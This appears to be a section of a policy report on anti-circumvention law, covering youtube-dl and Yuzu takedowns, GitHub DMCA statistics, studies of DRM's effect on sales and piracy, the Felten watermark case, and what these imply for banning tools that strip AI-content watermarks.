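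The Electronic Frontier Foundation took up the maintainers' case and argued in a letter to GitHub that the program didn't circumvent anything (EFF, 2020). YouTube sends every visitor the code that produces the "signature" needed to fetch a video, and EFF argued that youtube-dl runs this code just as a web browser does. The maintainers also replaced the references to songs. GitHub restored the project on November 16, after 24 days, and offered to restore its forks, according to Pixel Envy's *GitHub Reinstates youtube-dl After RIAA Demanded Its Removal*. No court had decided who was right, and in 2026 the judge in the Suno case was still asking how the downloading programs work.

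GitHub then made such removals harder to obtain. TechRadar's *GitHub reinstates popular YouTube downloader project* reports that GitHub promised to review claims on technical and legal grounds, leave the project up if the findings were not decisive, and provide a $1 million fund to defend developers. GitHub's *2021 Transparency Report* (2021) adds that the company offers users independent legal advice at its expense before it removes anything for circumvention. GitHub could do this because of a gap in American law. Section 512 of the copyright statute protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if it promptly removes infringing material after a notice, but EFF maintains that an accusation under section 1201 is not a valid notice of that kind.

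The record companies were more successful in Germany, where they sued Uberspace, the small company that hosted youtube-dl's website. In 2023 the regional court in Hamburg treated the rolling cipher as an effective technical protection and ordered Uberspace to stop hosting the site. Uberspace appealed but took the site offline that summer. By then the site mainly described the program and linked to GitHub for the download. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* confirms that the code is still on GitHub.

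youtube-dl declined anyway. Its maintainers issued no regular release for years after December 2021, and most users moved to yt-dlp, a fork whose developers update it often. The takedown doesn't seem to be the main cause, because GitHub had restored the project a year earlier and users were already complaining about slow updates. Lately YouTube's engineers have probably troubled yt-dlp more than the record companies' lawyers have. Since November 2025 users have needed an additional program, which runs YouTube's own scripts, to get full use of yt-dlp on YouTube.

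### Yuzu

Yuzu was a free emulator, a program that let ordinary computers run Nintendo Switch games. Candid.Technology notes that it contained none of Nintendo's cryptographic keys, so users had to supply their own. Nintendo still regarded Yuzu as a circumvention tool because the emulator used those keys to decrypt games.

Yuzu was free, but a company called Tropic Haze ran it and, based on figures in Total Gaming Network's report, earned roughly $30,000 a month from supporters who paid for early access to new versions. Nintendo sued Tropic Haze in February 2024. According to TechSpot, Nintendo alleged that people had downloaded a leaked copy of a new Zelda game more than a million times before its 2023 release, and that about 20% of the download links pointed them to Yuzu.

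Tropic Haze settled within a week for $2.4 million. Wilson Sonsini reports that it also had to give up Yuzu's domain name and circumvention tools, and stop supporting both Yuzu and Citra, its emulator for an older Nintendo console. Under terms quoted by Kotaku (2024), a violation would put the company and its members in contempt of court. Because the parties settled, no judge ruled on whether an emulator without keys breaks the tool ban.

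PC Gamer observed at the time that people had archived and shared the code before the developers took it down, which put it out of Nintendo's reach. New teams started forks within days. One fork, Suyu, was removed from GitLab that same month after a takedown notice and moved to its own server. On April 29 Nintendo sent GitHub a notice about re-uploaded copies, and GitHub removed 8,535 repositories in response. Under a GitHub rule quoted by Hitmarker, the site acts against a project's whole network if the project and its forks number more than 100 repositories and the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as much as the original.

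In October 2024 the lead developer of Ryujinx, the other major Switch emulator, stopped work after Nintendo offered him an agreement. Ryujinx shared no code with Yuzu, and Nintendo had not sued over it. Other programmers also continued developing Ryujinx's code. Later Yuzu forks such as Citron and Eden kept their main repositories on their own servers, where GitHub's rule about fork networks does not apply.

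### GitHub's yearly counts

GitHub publishes every DMCA takedown notice it acts on, along with yearly totals. The table shows the number of notices that allege circumvention and the number of projects GitHub took down after DMCA notices of any kind.

| Year | Notices alleging circumvention | Projects taken down, all DMCA notices |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 92 | 19,276 |
| 2022 | 365 | More than in 2023 |
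| 2023 | 406 | 20,517 |
| 2024 | 456 | 31,151 |
| 2025 | 645 | 47,228 |

GitHub received only 63 circumvention claims in 2020, the year of the youtube-dl dispute. Much of the tenfold rise in five years comes from a change to GitHub's complaint form. GitHub's *Exploring an increase in circumvention claims in our transparency data* (2024) explains that the company added questions about circumvention to the form on September 29, 2021, and claims jumped from about two a month to about 30. Most of the additional notices led to action on other grounds, such as ordinary copyright infringement, and the rate of takedowns based on circumvention alone stayed flat through 2023.

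The form can't explain the 41% rise in 2025. GitHub's *Developer policy update* attributes that year's record to a few very large takedowns, which is puzzling because one large takedown should add thousands of projects but only one claim. The explanation does fit the number of projects removed, since TorrentFreak found that August and November accounted for nearly half of the 2025 total.

Single notices had distorted the totals before. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* reports that 18,472 projects were taken down in the first half of 2024, up from 6,358 in the previous six months, and attributes most of the increase to one takedown. GitHub doesn't name it, but the Yuzu notice dates from the same period and would account for about 70% of the increase.

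As GitHub grew, takedowns fell as a share of its repositories. TorrentFreak (2024) calculated that GitHub hosted just under 40 million repositories in 2015 and took down 8,268 of them, or about 21 in every 100,000. By 2023 it hosted more than ten times as many, and the rate had fallen to about five in every 100,000.

The largest known case came in November 2026. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a free program that unlocked the paid features of Wand, an app for cheating in single-player games. Wand's owner complained about four files, and GitHub acted against the whole network of about 102,000 repositories, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The network was so large because the developer offered no finished program and told users to build one in their own forks. The figure therefore counts people who wanted to use the tool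 and is little evidence of how many could have maintained it.

Wand's owner had alleged both circumvention and copyright infringement, but GitHub's explanation of the takedown doesn't mention circumvention. In 2024, the same company had made both claims against an earlier unlocker. GitHub found too little information to support the circumvention claim and acted on the copyright claims instead. Complaints are evidently easier to make when the tool contains the complainant's own code. Complaints about tools that remove AI marks will often lack that advantage, because such a tool need not copy anything from the company that made the mark.

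### What a takedown costs a free project

The darknet argument is about whether people can get a copy of the code. The main reply is that people with a copy still need a working program, and that takedowns make the program harder to update, trust and install.

Yuzu supports this reply best. The settlement removed an organized team and its income, and the volunteers who took over had to start again without either, while Nintendo kept issuing new games and system software. The settlement also affected other projects. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer of Drastic, another emulator of a Nintendo console, began giving the app away the day after the settlement. Wand-Enhancer also supports the reply. Van der Sar reports that its developer deleted the four files within days and stopped maintaining the program on November 20, although some 1,100 forks were still online.

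Takedowns plausibly make circumvention code harder to trust, but nobody seems to have measured this effect. Once an official project disappears, users have to choose among copies from strangers, any of which could contain malware. The apparently fraudulent shop that offered DVD X Copy after its maker closed illustrates this risk. A count of tampered copies before and after a takedown would help measure the effect, but none exists for DeCSS, youtube-dl or Yuzu.

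The best evidence of the effect on ease of use is that Debian, Ubuntu and HandBrake leave an extra step to people who want to open an encrypted DVD. The step is small, and a determined person only has to do it once, by following a short guide. It matters more for people who would use a feature if it were built in but won't go looking for it.

DeCSS otherwise supports Biddle and colleagues' argument almost completely. The studios won in court, but one of the world's most popular media players still came to include DVD decryption, because CSS never changed and a single solution kept working. Citra, Tropic Haze's other emulator, also fits that explanation. It emulated the Nintendo 3DS, which was no longer getting new games. Volunteers combined two of Citra's forks into a successor called Azahar, released in 2025, about a year after the settlement.

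## Measured effects on copying and sales

Lawsuits and takedowns show what happened to suppliers of circumvention tools, but not whether people copied less or bought more as a result. Economists, trade bodies and governments have tried to measure copying and sales directly. Their figures are useful for assessing what locks do and what delaying copying is worth, but much less useful for assessing the legal ban on circumvention, because its effects are hard to separate from those of other factors.

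### Why the ban is hard to isolate

The effect of a ban on circumvention is the difference between how much people copy with the ban and how much they would copy without it, given the same lock. Nobody can observe both at once, so a researcher needs a place or time where the ban changed and everything else stayed the same.

The United States around 2000 is a poor place to measure the effect of a ban on circumvention, because music file sharing arrived soon after the ban. Congress passed it in October 1998, and Napster, the first popular file-sharing network for music, appeared in June 1999. *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* (Zhang, 2014) cites industry figures that put American music sales at $14.6 billion in 1999 and $7.7 billion in 2009. *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (Rechardt, 2025) reports that worldwide revenue from recorded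 music rose from $14 billion in 2014 to $29.6 billion in 2024, when most large markets had a ban. Since the same kind of law was in force during both the fall and the recovery, it can't explain the difference between them.

Digital locks, prices and legal services also changed together. When Apple opened its iTunes Music Store in April 2003, American buyers got a new digital lock, a new price of 99 cents a song, and a legal shop that was easier to use than most pirate networks. Any later change in copying could have come from any one of these or from a combination of them.

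A comparison between countries would be better, because they adopted the ban at different times, France in 2006 and Canada in 2012, for example. A researcher could check whether copying fell in Canada after 2012 relative to countries whose law did not change that year. Canadians could still download circumvention tools from abroad, so the comparison would understate the effect of a worldwide ban. Canada's reform also changed other copyright rules, including the damages that private infringers owe.

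Zhang's study of music, William Volckmann's study of PC games and the surveys of stream ripping do not separate the effect of the legal ban on circumvention from the effect of the lock.

### What happened when EMI dropped its locks

In April 2007, EMI, then one of the four major record companies, surprised its competitors by announcing that it would remove the locks from all the music it sold online. The other three did not fully follow until April 2009, so for about two years a shopper could buy an EMI album without a lock while a comparable Sony album usually still had one.

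Zhang collected monthly US sales figures for 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before the change. The study compares the growth or decline in EMI's online sales with that of the other three companies over the same months. Subtracting one from the other removes the effect of anything that affected all the companies alike, such as the recession. The calculation also adjusts for lasting differences between albums and uses each album's monthly physical sales to measure its current popularity.

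EMI's online sales rose by about 10% relative to its competitors', with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 18%. EMI's former head of digital operations also remembered a rise of about 10%. The clear gains went to obscure records. Albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30%, while albums that had sold more than a million showed no statistically significant change. The estimate for the million-sellers is very imprecise, ranging from a loss of about a third to a gain of nearly a quarter. Those albums made up 69% of sales in the sample, so the study does not establish whether locks protected the records that earned the most.

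Zhang thinks removing locks increased music sales because people shared unlocked songs with friends, who discovered the artist and bought more. If so, sales should also have risen for the albums that some EMI artists, such as Al Green, had made for competing labels, which still had locks. Sales of the low-selling ones did rise by about a fifth. But sales of those that had sold between 100,000 and a million copies fell by about a fifth, which is hard to explain by discovery alone. In Apple's store, the unlocked files also had better sound than the locked ones and, for the first few months, cost more per song, so some of the effect may have had little to do with sharing.

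At the time, the same music was also sold on CD, usually without encryption. Someone who wanted to copy an EMI album didn't need to break the lock on the download, so the lock can't have delayed copying by much. Zhang had no data on piracy and accepts that it may have risen after the change, so the study can't show how much copying the locks prevented.

Zhang's study also can't isolate the effect of the legal ban on circumvention. Section 1201 applied throughout, but once EMI removed its locks, the section had nothing left to protect on those files. The study therefore measures the combined effect of lock and ban, with ordinary copyright still in force. Together they seem to have reduced sales of EMI's less popular albums. If an owner does better without a lock, a ban on breaking it doesn't make the lock worth having. Zhang cautions that dropping the locks might not be profitable in countries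 with weak copyright enforcement.

### Surveys of stream ripping

Record companies have been suing stream-ripping sites since 2016, so a fall in stream ripping might show that enforcement works. IFPI, the international trade body for record companies, has repeatedly surveyed internet users about it. TorrentFreak's *Stream Ripping Piracy Goes From Bad to Worse, Music Industry Reports* reports that 35% of respondents did it in 2017, up from 30% a year earlier. Statista gives 27% for both the 2021 and 2022 editions of the survey. The 2023 edition, which seems to be the latest, polled over 43,000 people and found 26%, according to TorrentFreak's *Music Piracy Remains a Widespread Problem, Particularly in Emerging Countries*.

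IFPI changed the set of countries between editions, which could account for part of the nine-percentage-point drop that began around the time YouTube-mp3 closed. In emerging countries, well over half of the online population pirates music, far above the average, so adding or dropping a couple of these countries could move the total by several points even if nobody changed their habits.

Official figures don't settle whether music piracy is falling. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Online copyright infringement tracker survey (13th Wave)* (2025) covers people aged 12 and over. TorrentFreak's *UK Live Sports Piracy Sets New Record* (2025) reports that the survey's infringement rate for music was 24% in 2015, 25% in 2022 and 26% in 2024, though the method changed during that period. In the European Union, music piracy has fallen 75% since 2017, according to RouteNote, a music distributor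 summarizing a study by the EU's intellectual property office. Bornas Cayuela (2026), in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, puts the EU rate for music at 0.6 accesses per internet user per month in 2023.

Both could be right, because the British survey counts people who infringe, while the European study counts visits to pirate sites. Someone who switches from a ripping website to yt-dlp drops out of the European figures but should still appear in the British ones. Neither the British nor the European rate separates out stream ripping.

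The legal alternative improved greatly over the same period. Spotify grew from 15 million paying subscribers in 2014 to 263 million in 2024, as Rechardt notes, and a subscription lets people save songs for offline listening, which is much of what a stream ripper offers. Global music revenue grew by another 6.4% in 2025, to $31.7 billion, helped by paid streaming (Interaksyon's *Streaming boosts global music revenues once again in 2025, report shows* (2026)). But price still matters, as Piracy Monitor's *IFPI* reports that 55% of the stream rippers in the 2023 survey did it to avoid paying for a subscription.

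These surveys can't distinguish the effect of a successful lawsuit from that of a better subscription service. The main anti-circumvention laws were in place before the surveys began, so the trend could at most show the effect of enforcing them more vigorously. The headline figures can't measure delay, because they count people who rip streams without recording how long they waited for a tool that worked.

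### What a few weeks of delay are worth

The best evidence on delay comes from Denuvo, a software lock that publishers have added to PC games since 2014. Each protected game needs its own crack, and the time this takes varies a lot. Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, used that variation to estimate what an early crack costs. The study covered 86 games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and December 2022, according to WN Hub.

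The method works only if the timing of a crack is close to random. If crackers always went for the most popular games first, a comparison of early and late cracks would confuse the effect of popularity with the effect of piracy. heise's *Games* reports that price and ratings did not predict which games fell sooner, which supports the method, although crackers could still respond to something that Volckmann didn't measure. The revenue figures are estimates, because Volckmann used Steam reviews and player counts in place of sales data, according to Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy*.

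The table applies the results to an imaginary game that would earn $10 million if nobody ever cracked it.

| Time of the crack | Share of revenue lost | Loss on the $10 million game |
|---|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% | $2 million |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% | $500,000 |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero | Close to zero |

Delaying a crack from release week until week six saves the publisher $1.5 million, or about $250,000 per week. Delaying it another six weeks saves only about $500,000 more. After that, further delay saves almost nothing, because the game has little revenue left to lose. A lock that always fails after three months is therefore worth nearly as much as one that never fails. A publisher could make money from the lock even if the darknet argument, that one leaked copy eventually supplies everyone, is entirely correct.

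Publishers therefore also have little reason to keep Denuvo, which many players resent, on older games. Volckmann suggested removing it after twelve weeks. Some publishers already do something similar. According to InternetUA's *Denuvo тріщить по швах* (2026), Square Enix often removes it after half a year.

These figures estimate the value of a week's delay in breaking a lock, but they don't show that the law causes any delay. American and European bans covered the games throughout the study, so Volckmann was comparing locks that lasted with locks that didn't. To value the ban, one would also need to know how many weeks it adds, and that number is missing.

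Denuvo's protection seems to last fewer weeks than it used to. A cracker called voices38 needed only about a month to defeat the protection on Capcom's *Pragmata*, InternetUA reports, and a new LEGO Batman game lost its protection almost as soon as it appeared on Steam. By Volckmann's estimates, the *Pragmata* crack would cost the publisher between 5% and 20% of revenue, and the LEGO Batman crack close to 20%. Other people use a "hypervisor" bypass, which leaves Denuvo in place but requires the player to turn off some of Windows' security features.

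In September 2026 Denuvo sued the cracker voices38 over cracks for 26 games, according to VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026). voices38 apparently kept cracking games (the Hungarian magazine PCGURU's *A Denuvo beperelte korunk kalózkirályát, de az ugyanúgy folytatja a játékok feltörését* (2026)). But later that month a group known for hypervisor-based bypasses of Denuvo reportedly broke up after a member cited legal action as a concern (TweakTown's *Piracy group behind hypervisor-based Denuvo bypasses disbands following Denuvo's lawsuit against voices38* (2026)).

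That may be a case of the law removing a supplier while the lock stayed the same, a change the larger studies lack. But it is only one group, and its members may have had other reasons to stop. To learn whether the lawsuit gave publishers more time, somebody would have to check whether new games now last longer before a crack or bypass appears.

The evidence from the games suggests that delaying the removal of AI marks helps only where the content loses its value quickly. A forged clip of a central banker announcing a rate cut might move markets for an hour, so a forger who needs a day to strip its mark has missed the chance. A fake sexual picture of a real person can do as much damage next year as today, so its maker can wait for a better removal tool.

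## Effects on research and free speech

A ban on removal tools also affects people who don't intend to copy or deceive, mainly researchers who break watermarks to test their strength. The best-known clash between academic research and copyright law's ban on circumvention tools was about watermarks.

### The music industry's challenge

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a consortium of music-industry companies, invited the public to break six technologies for protecting songs, four of which were watermarks. A music player built to SDMI's rules would use the mark to reject songs that somebody had compressed, as people usually did before sharing them online. For each watermark, SDMI supplied one song both with and without the mark, and a second song only with it. Entrants had about three weeks to make a version of the second song that sounded the same but in which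 SDMI's online checker found no mark.

A team from Princeton and Rice universities, led by the computer scientist Edward Felten, reported in *Reading Between the Lines* (Craver, Wu et al., 2001) that they had done this for all four watermarks, though SDMI disputed their success. SDMI offered a small cash payment to successful entrants who promised to keep their findings secret, but the team turned it down so that they could publish.

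The Information Hiding Workshop, an academic conference, accepted their paper for its April 2001 meeting in Pittsburgh. The reviewers had ranked it highly, according to a court declaration posted by EFF (2001). On April 9 Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the RIAA, the record companies' association, wrote to Felten on SDMI's behalf. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) pointed out that one of the watermarks, made by the company Verance, was already in commercial use. He warned that publication could expose the team to action under the DMCA, and urged Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the workshop's copies were destroyed. The letter also went to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department and the naval laboratory where the workshop's program chair worked.

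The team withdrew the paper, and Felten (2001) told the workshop on April 26 that going to court is slow, expensive and unpredictable, however weak the other side's case. The same day, the RIAA and SDMI announced that they had never intended to sue. The researchers didn't find this reassuring enough, and in June they asked a federal court in New Jersey to declare that they could publish. USENIX, a computing association, joined the suit. The industry then promised not to sue over the paper, and the team presented it at a USENIX conference that August.

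Judge Garrett Brown dismissed the suit in November because he saw no live dispute. In the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Final Hearing Transcript, Felten v. RIAA* (2001), he reasons that feeling chilled is not enough without an immediate threat, and that the team had by then published all its papers. One item was still unpublished, a program called Tiny Warp that defeated one of the watermarks. The team's lawyer told Brown that the DMCA "absolutely" prohibited its publication, and Brown let the team file it under seal. (The paper, as posted by Princeton's computer science department, includes a short program for attacking the same watermark, so the line between a paper and a tool was already thin.)

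Felten's team decided not to appeal. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reports that the government had told the court that the DMCA does not apply to scientists studying access controls, and that the RIAA now said Felten should publish. The researchers accepted both statements but would have preferred an enforceable ruling.

The threat delayed one paper by four months, though the defendants maintained that it was available on the internet in the meantime. It also affected people and work that the letter never mentioned. The workshop's program chair briefly removed the paper from the program before a higher committee overruled him. Rice hired outside lawyers. The team tried to withdraw a second, similar paper from another conference, and failed only because the organizers had already burned it onto CDs. Felten's lawyer also thought that Felten could face criminal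 charges over an article for *Scientific American*, because the magazine pays its writers and the criminal provision covers violations for financial gain.

An AI company would have trouble sending the same letter today. SDMI's watermarks were arguably part of a lock, because players were supposed to act on them, but section 1201 doesn't cover a mark that only provides information. A new ban on tools for removing AI marks would give the company a legal basis for such a letter, and the company would have the same commercial reason to send one.

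### What researchers report

Three surveys give figures on how often this happens to researchers who never make the news. All three cover security research in general, meaning the search for flaws in software and devices, and none included questions about watermarks.

In 2016, a working group convened by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Vulnerability Disclosure Attitudes and Actions*. In 2017, *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research*, by Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues, surveyed people who had posted on security mailing lists. The newest survey, *Under Pressure* (2026), is a pilot by two journalists, Doe and Whittaker, and covers journalists as well as researchers.

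| Survey | Respondents | Signs of a chill | Signs against a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA | 414 researchers | 60% named legal threats as a reason they might not work with a company to disclose a flaw | 92% generally coordinated disclosure; about 4% typically kept flaws to themselves |
| Gamero-Garrido and colleagues | 110 researchers | 38% had passed over a target because of legal concerns; 22% had received a legal threat | Legal concerns did not drive the choices of most respondents; two people had been sued |
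| Doe and Whittaker | 90 researchers and 22 journalists | 44% said fear of threats had affected their work | 63% of those who received a legal threat changed or retracted nothing |

The second survey has the most careful design. Respondents rated five possible reasons for not studying a product, such as lack of time or computing power, without knowing that the researchers cared only about the legal one. They were about 1.5 times as likely to agree strongly with the legal reason as with the average of the other four, but also slightly more likely to disagree strongly with it. Legal risk seems to matter a great deal to some researchers and not at all to others, which an average would hide. For example, one respondent "sat on a vuln for a decade," while another took a threat as a reason to publish.

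The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, interviewed 20 researchers, half of them academics. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2018) in *The DMCA and its Chilling Effects on Research*, lists technical and ethical limits alongside legal ones and says the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, weighed especially heavily in their decisions. Help Net Security's *How security researchers deal with risks stemming from their activities* notes that the first interviewees suggested others, so the sample probably leans toward people who know one another and share worries.

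For a larger study published in 2026, Sunoo Park and Daniel Thomas interviewed 36 American and British researchers who had personally dealt with legal risk, and eight professionals who help such people. The interviews covered 130 projects and incidents, according to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post on the blog of disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection of security researchers. Some interviewees had abandoned projects or kept flaws secret, while others had gone ahead despite the risk. Interviewees named contract law most often as a source of risk, followed by the CFAA and then the DMCA, according to the team's own summary, *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026).

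A company's terms of service can forbid research that no statute forbids. The EU's code on AI marking has providers include a ban on removing marks in their terms, and a researcher who generates test pictures with a commercial system accepts those terms. So although Europe has no general ban on removing marks, these contracts may still discourage watermark research unless providers make an exception for it.

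Self-reports are fairly good evidence that somebody received a lawyer's letter, but weaker evidence that fear stopped a project, because researchers drop projects for mixed reasons that they may not be able to separate themselves. The samples are biased in both directions. People who had a bad experience are more likely to answer a survey about threats, but those who left the field because of such an experience are unlikely to see the survey. "Fear of threats" in Doe and Whittaker's survey also includes threats from criminals.

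There is a fairly strong case that anti-circumvention law in particular does not have a large chilling effect on research. Most researchers carry on, the DMCA is only one of several worries, and there seems to be no American case in which a court punished an academic under section 1201 for publishing a paper. Xiao and Sellars (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, think the old risks under the DMCA and the CFAA are better understood now and in some respects much smaller. The lack of court cases doesn't prove much by itself, since there would also be none if researchers gave in early, as Felten did at first. Overall, the law appears to seriously deter a minority, and it probably deters people without a university or an employer behind them more than others.

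### Exemptions in copyright law

Congress wrote research exemptions into section 1201 from the start. One lets people break locks for encryption research if they obtained the work lawfully, need to break the lock for the research, and tried in good faith to get permission. It also lets them build the tools they need and share them with collaborators or with someone checking their results. Another covers security testing, but only if the computer's owner or operator authorizes it.

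The statute's exemptions for encryption research and security testing would not have helped Felten much. The statute defines encryption as scrambling and unscrambling information, which a watermark does not do, and the security testing exemption covers computer systems, not songs. Publishing a tool for everyone also goes well beyond sharing it with collaborators.

The duty to ask permission is a significant obstacle to research. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues had four researchers ask 75 companies for permission to test a product. Fifteen agreed, usually with conditions, and four of these wanted editorial control over the published results. Five refused, and most of the rest never replied. Academics got permission from 13 of 33 companies and independent researchers from two of 20, excluding companies that may not have received the request and those with which the researchers broke off contact.

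The Librarian of Congress can also grant exemptions from the act ban through a rulemaking held every three years. In 2015 the Librarian adopted a broad exemption for good-faith security research. The Center for Democracy & Technology was among those that asked the Librarian to renew and expand it in the next round. Its filing described how researchers had found a way to control a Jeep remotely (Center for Democracy & Technology). The Librarian widened the exemption in 2018 and 2021 and renewed it in October 2024. But interviewees told Park and Thomas that a temporary exemption did not fully settle their fears. The exemption also leaves the tool bans in force.

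In the 2024 round, researchers asked for a new exemption to study bias and other aspects of trustworthiness in generative AI. They feared that probing a model in ways its maker had tried to block would count as circumvention. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) had described the same risk and proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers. The Register of Copyrights recommended against the exemption, and the Librarian rejected it that October. The Register accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms. For example, a company can close a researcher's account, and an exemption from section 1201 would not reopen it. The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies were better placed to act.

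The current exemptions run until October 2027, when the next rulemaking round is due to finish. The 2024 refusal changes little for watermark research, because removing an AI mark does not circumvent anything that section 1201 protects. The refusal does show how an exemption can fail to match the problem. If a legislature banned mark removal and left exemptions to a later rulemaking, researchers would also go without protection for up to three years, while companies replace their watermarks much more often than that.

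### May a researcher publish the code?

The U.S. Senate text of the AI Labeling Act includes an exemption that lets good-faith researchers remove marks for testing without asking the company's permission or proving their credentials. This exemption is more generous than the one for encryption research.

Suppose a doctoral student finds that a widely used image watermark fails under certain processing. She writes a program to show this, uses it to strip the mark from 1,000 test pictures, and publishes a paper. She also posts the program on GitHub, describing it in one line as a tool that removes the watermark.

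The researcher's stripping of the marks is plainly lawful. Writing the program is probably lawful too, even though the tool ban covers manufacture, because she could hardly perform the permitted tests without one. The paper should also be safe, because the ban covers technologies, products and services rather than descriptions of them.

Posting the program is the legally doubtful step, because it arguably offers a technology to the public. Its legality then depends on the bill's three tests for banned tools. The marketing test requires an intent to deceive, which the researcher doesn't have. The design test is harder for her to pass, because a "substantial likelihood" of deceiving somebody is enough to fail it. If thousands of strangers download the program, a plaintiff could argue that some were bound to use it for fakes. The test on other uses does not mention deception, but she can answer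 that her code has an expressive purpose, which is to show other researchers exactly how the attack works, and that an accurate description is not promotion. Both answers seem reasonable, but no court has considered them.

The research clause might protect a researcher even if her tool met one of the tests for the tool ban. The bill expressly states that its exception for libraries and schools is no defense to the ban, but it places no such limit on the research clause. A court could infer that Congress wanted to give researchers more freedom. It could also infer the opposite, because the clause lists only acts, while the older exemption for encryption research expressly mentions tools.

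This gap is worth closing because other researchers need the code to check a claim that a watermark fails, and companies need it to test their repairs. An explicit right to publish could be abused, since anyone selling a watermark remover could call it a research project. Under the encryption exemption, courts address that problem by considering how a researcher spread the findings, and whether the method was reasonably calculated to advance knowledge or to help people infringe. A similar test would protect the student's repository but not a one-click removal website labeled as research.

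Without such a clause, the likely plaintiff is the company whose watermark she broke, since the bill gives AI companies a right to sue. She might well win, but the threat of a suit could still deter her, as it did Felten's team, who withdrew their paper even though they thought they had the better case.

### When code counts as speech

The First Amendment could protect the student even if the statute didn't. On November 28, 2001, the day Judge Brown dismissed Felten's suit, the Second Circuit decided the appeal of Eric Corley, the magazine publisher who had posted the DVD-decryption program DeCSS. The court agreed with Corley that computer code is speech, reasoning that programmers use it to communicate ideas and that it does not lose protection merely because a machine can run it.

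Corley still lost, because code also performs a function. A person who understands nothing about encryption can unlock a film with DeCSS by clicking a mouse. The court held that the tool ban targeted that function, regardless of any idea the code expressed. Judges call such a rule content-neutral and test it less strictly than a rule against a particular message. The government must show that the rule serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary, but it does not have to choose the least restrictive method. The court found that the ban met this test as a way to prevent film piracy, and it upheld the order against posting the program and linking to it.

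Two decades later the D.C. Circuit took the same approach in Green v. Department of Justice. Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer, wanted to publish a book about breaking security systems. Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device that bypassed the encryption on high-definition video and to publish its code. In 2022 the court refused to block enforcement of section 1201 while the case went on. The government had conceded that the law did not prohibit Green's book. The court rejected Huang's request because the ban targeted circumvention and the tools for it, regardless of any message in the code, and probably passed the test. In 2024 the court also rejected the argument that section 1201 was invalid as a whole because it prevents too much fair use.

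These precedents would help defend a ban on tools for removing AI marks. A court would probably treat the ban as content-neutral, because it would target what a program does and apply equally whether the program strips marks from political satire or from holiday pictures. But a challenger would have a real argument that the law's purpose is to control what a picture communicates. Removing an AI mark causes harm only because viewers no longer receive the statement "AI made this" and form a false belief, whereas breaking a film's encryption causes harm by letting people copy the film, regardless of what anyone believes. If a court agreed with the challenger, it would demand a much stronger justification for the law, and few laws meet that standard.

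Suppose the ordinary test applies. Whether the ban includes an intent to deceive would then matter a great deal:

- **Without intent.** A ban on any program that mainly removes AI marks would affect many people who deceive nobody, including a teacher who wants a clean slide and the doctoral student with her repository. The government would have to explain why it needs to take the tool away from all of them. In Corley it could say that almost every use of DeCSS unlocked a film without the studio's permission. It could not say that almost every removal of an AI mark deceives somebody.
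- **With intent.** A ban limited to suppliers who mean to help deceive people burdens far less lawful speech and would very likely survive if it also required some real harm. Intent alone might not be enough. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, in United States v. Alvarez, because the government may not punish a lie simply for being a lie. Fraud, forgery and impersonation are easier to punish because they involve more than a falsehood.

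The state-of-mind requirement makes the ban constitutionally safe but also easy to avoid. A developer can post a tool for removing provenance marks with a note saying that it is for education, and a plaintiff would have to prove otherwise. Prosecutors lost the ElcomSoft case because they failed to prove the defendant's state of mind, which was probably easier to prove than the one required here.

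The AI Labeling Act falls between the two versions. Its weakest part, constitutionally, is the test that doesn't require deception. That test depends on how a tool is promoted, but the bill does not generally prohibit individuals from removing a mark, so a seller who advertises a remover may be advertising a tool for a lawful act. Truthful advertising for lawful products has First Amendment protection. The bill also bars courts from imposing a "prior restraint on free speech or the press." That clause may not protect programmers, because section 1201's enforcement provisions contain nearly the same words and a court still ordered Corley to take down DeCSS.

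The distinction these cases draw between a paper and a program may not last in practice. In 2001 it took skill to turn a description of an attack into working software. Coding models can now often write that software from the paper alone. That weakens the reason for suppressing the student's code, since her paper supplies nearly the same thing, but it could also tempt legislators to restrict papers. A ban on explaining how a watermark fails would be much harder to defend in court than the ban in Corley.

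### Removing a mark to protect someone

Some people strip marks because the mark could identify them or somebody they want to protect. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026) quotes a scenario from WITNESS, a human rights group that generally supports transparency rules for AI. A documentary maker uses editing software that writes Content Credentials, the signed origin records of the C2PA standard. She entered her name and email address when she installed the software, and by default it attaches her account details to every file she exports. She films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organize, then tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but the file includes her name.

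The scenario is invented, but it could happen without any malfunction. WITNESS considers journalists and human rights defenders the most exposed, and adds that checking a credential can leave a record of who looked at what. A government could also require people to attach their identity before they publish, without any change to the standard. In the United States, such a requirement would face a strong constitutional objection, because the Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets since 1995. Many other countries offer no such protection.

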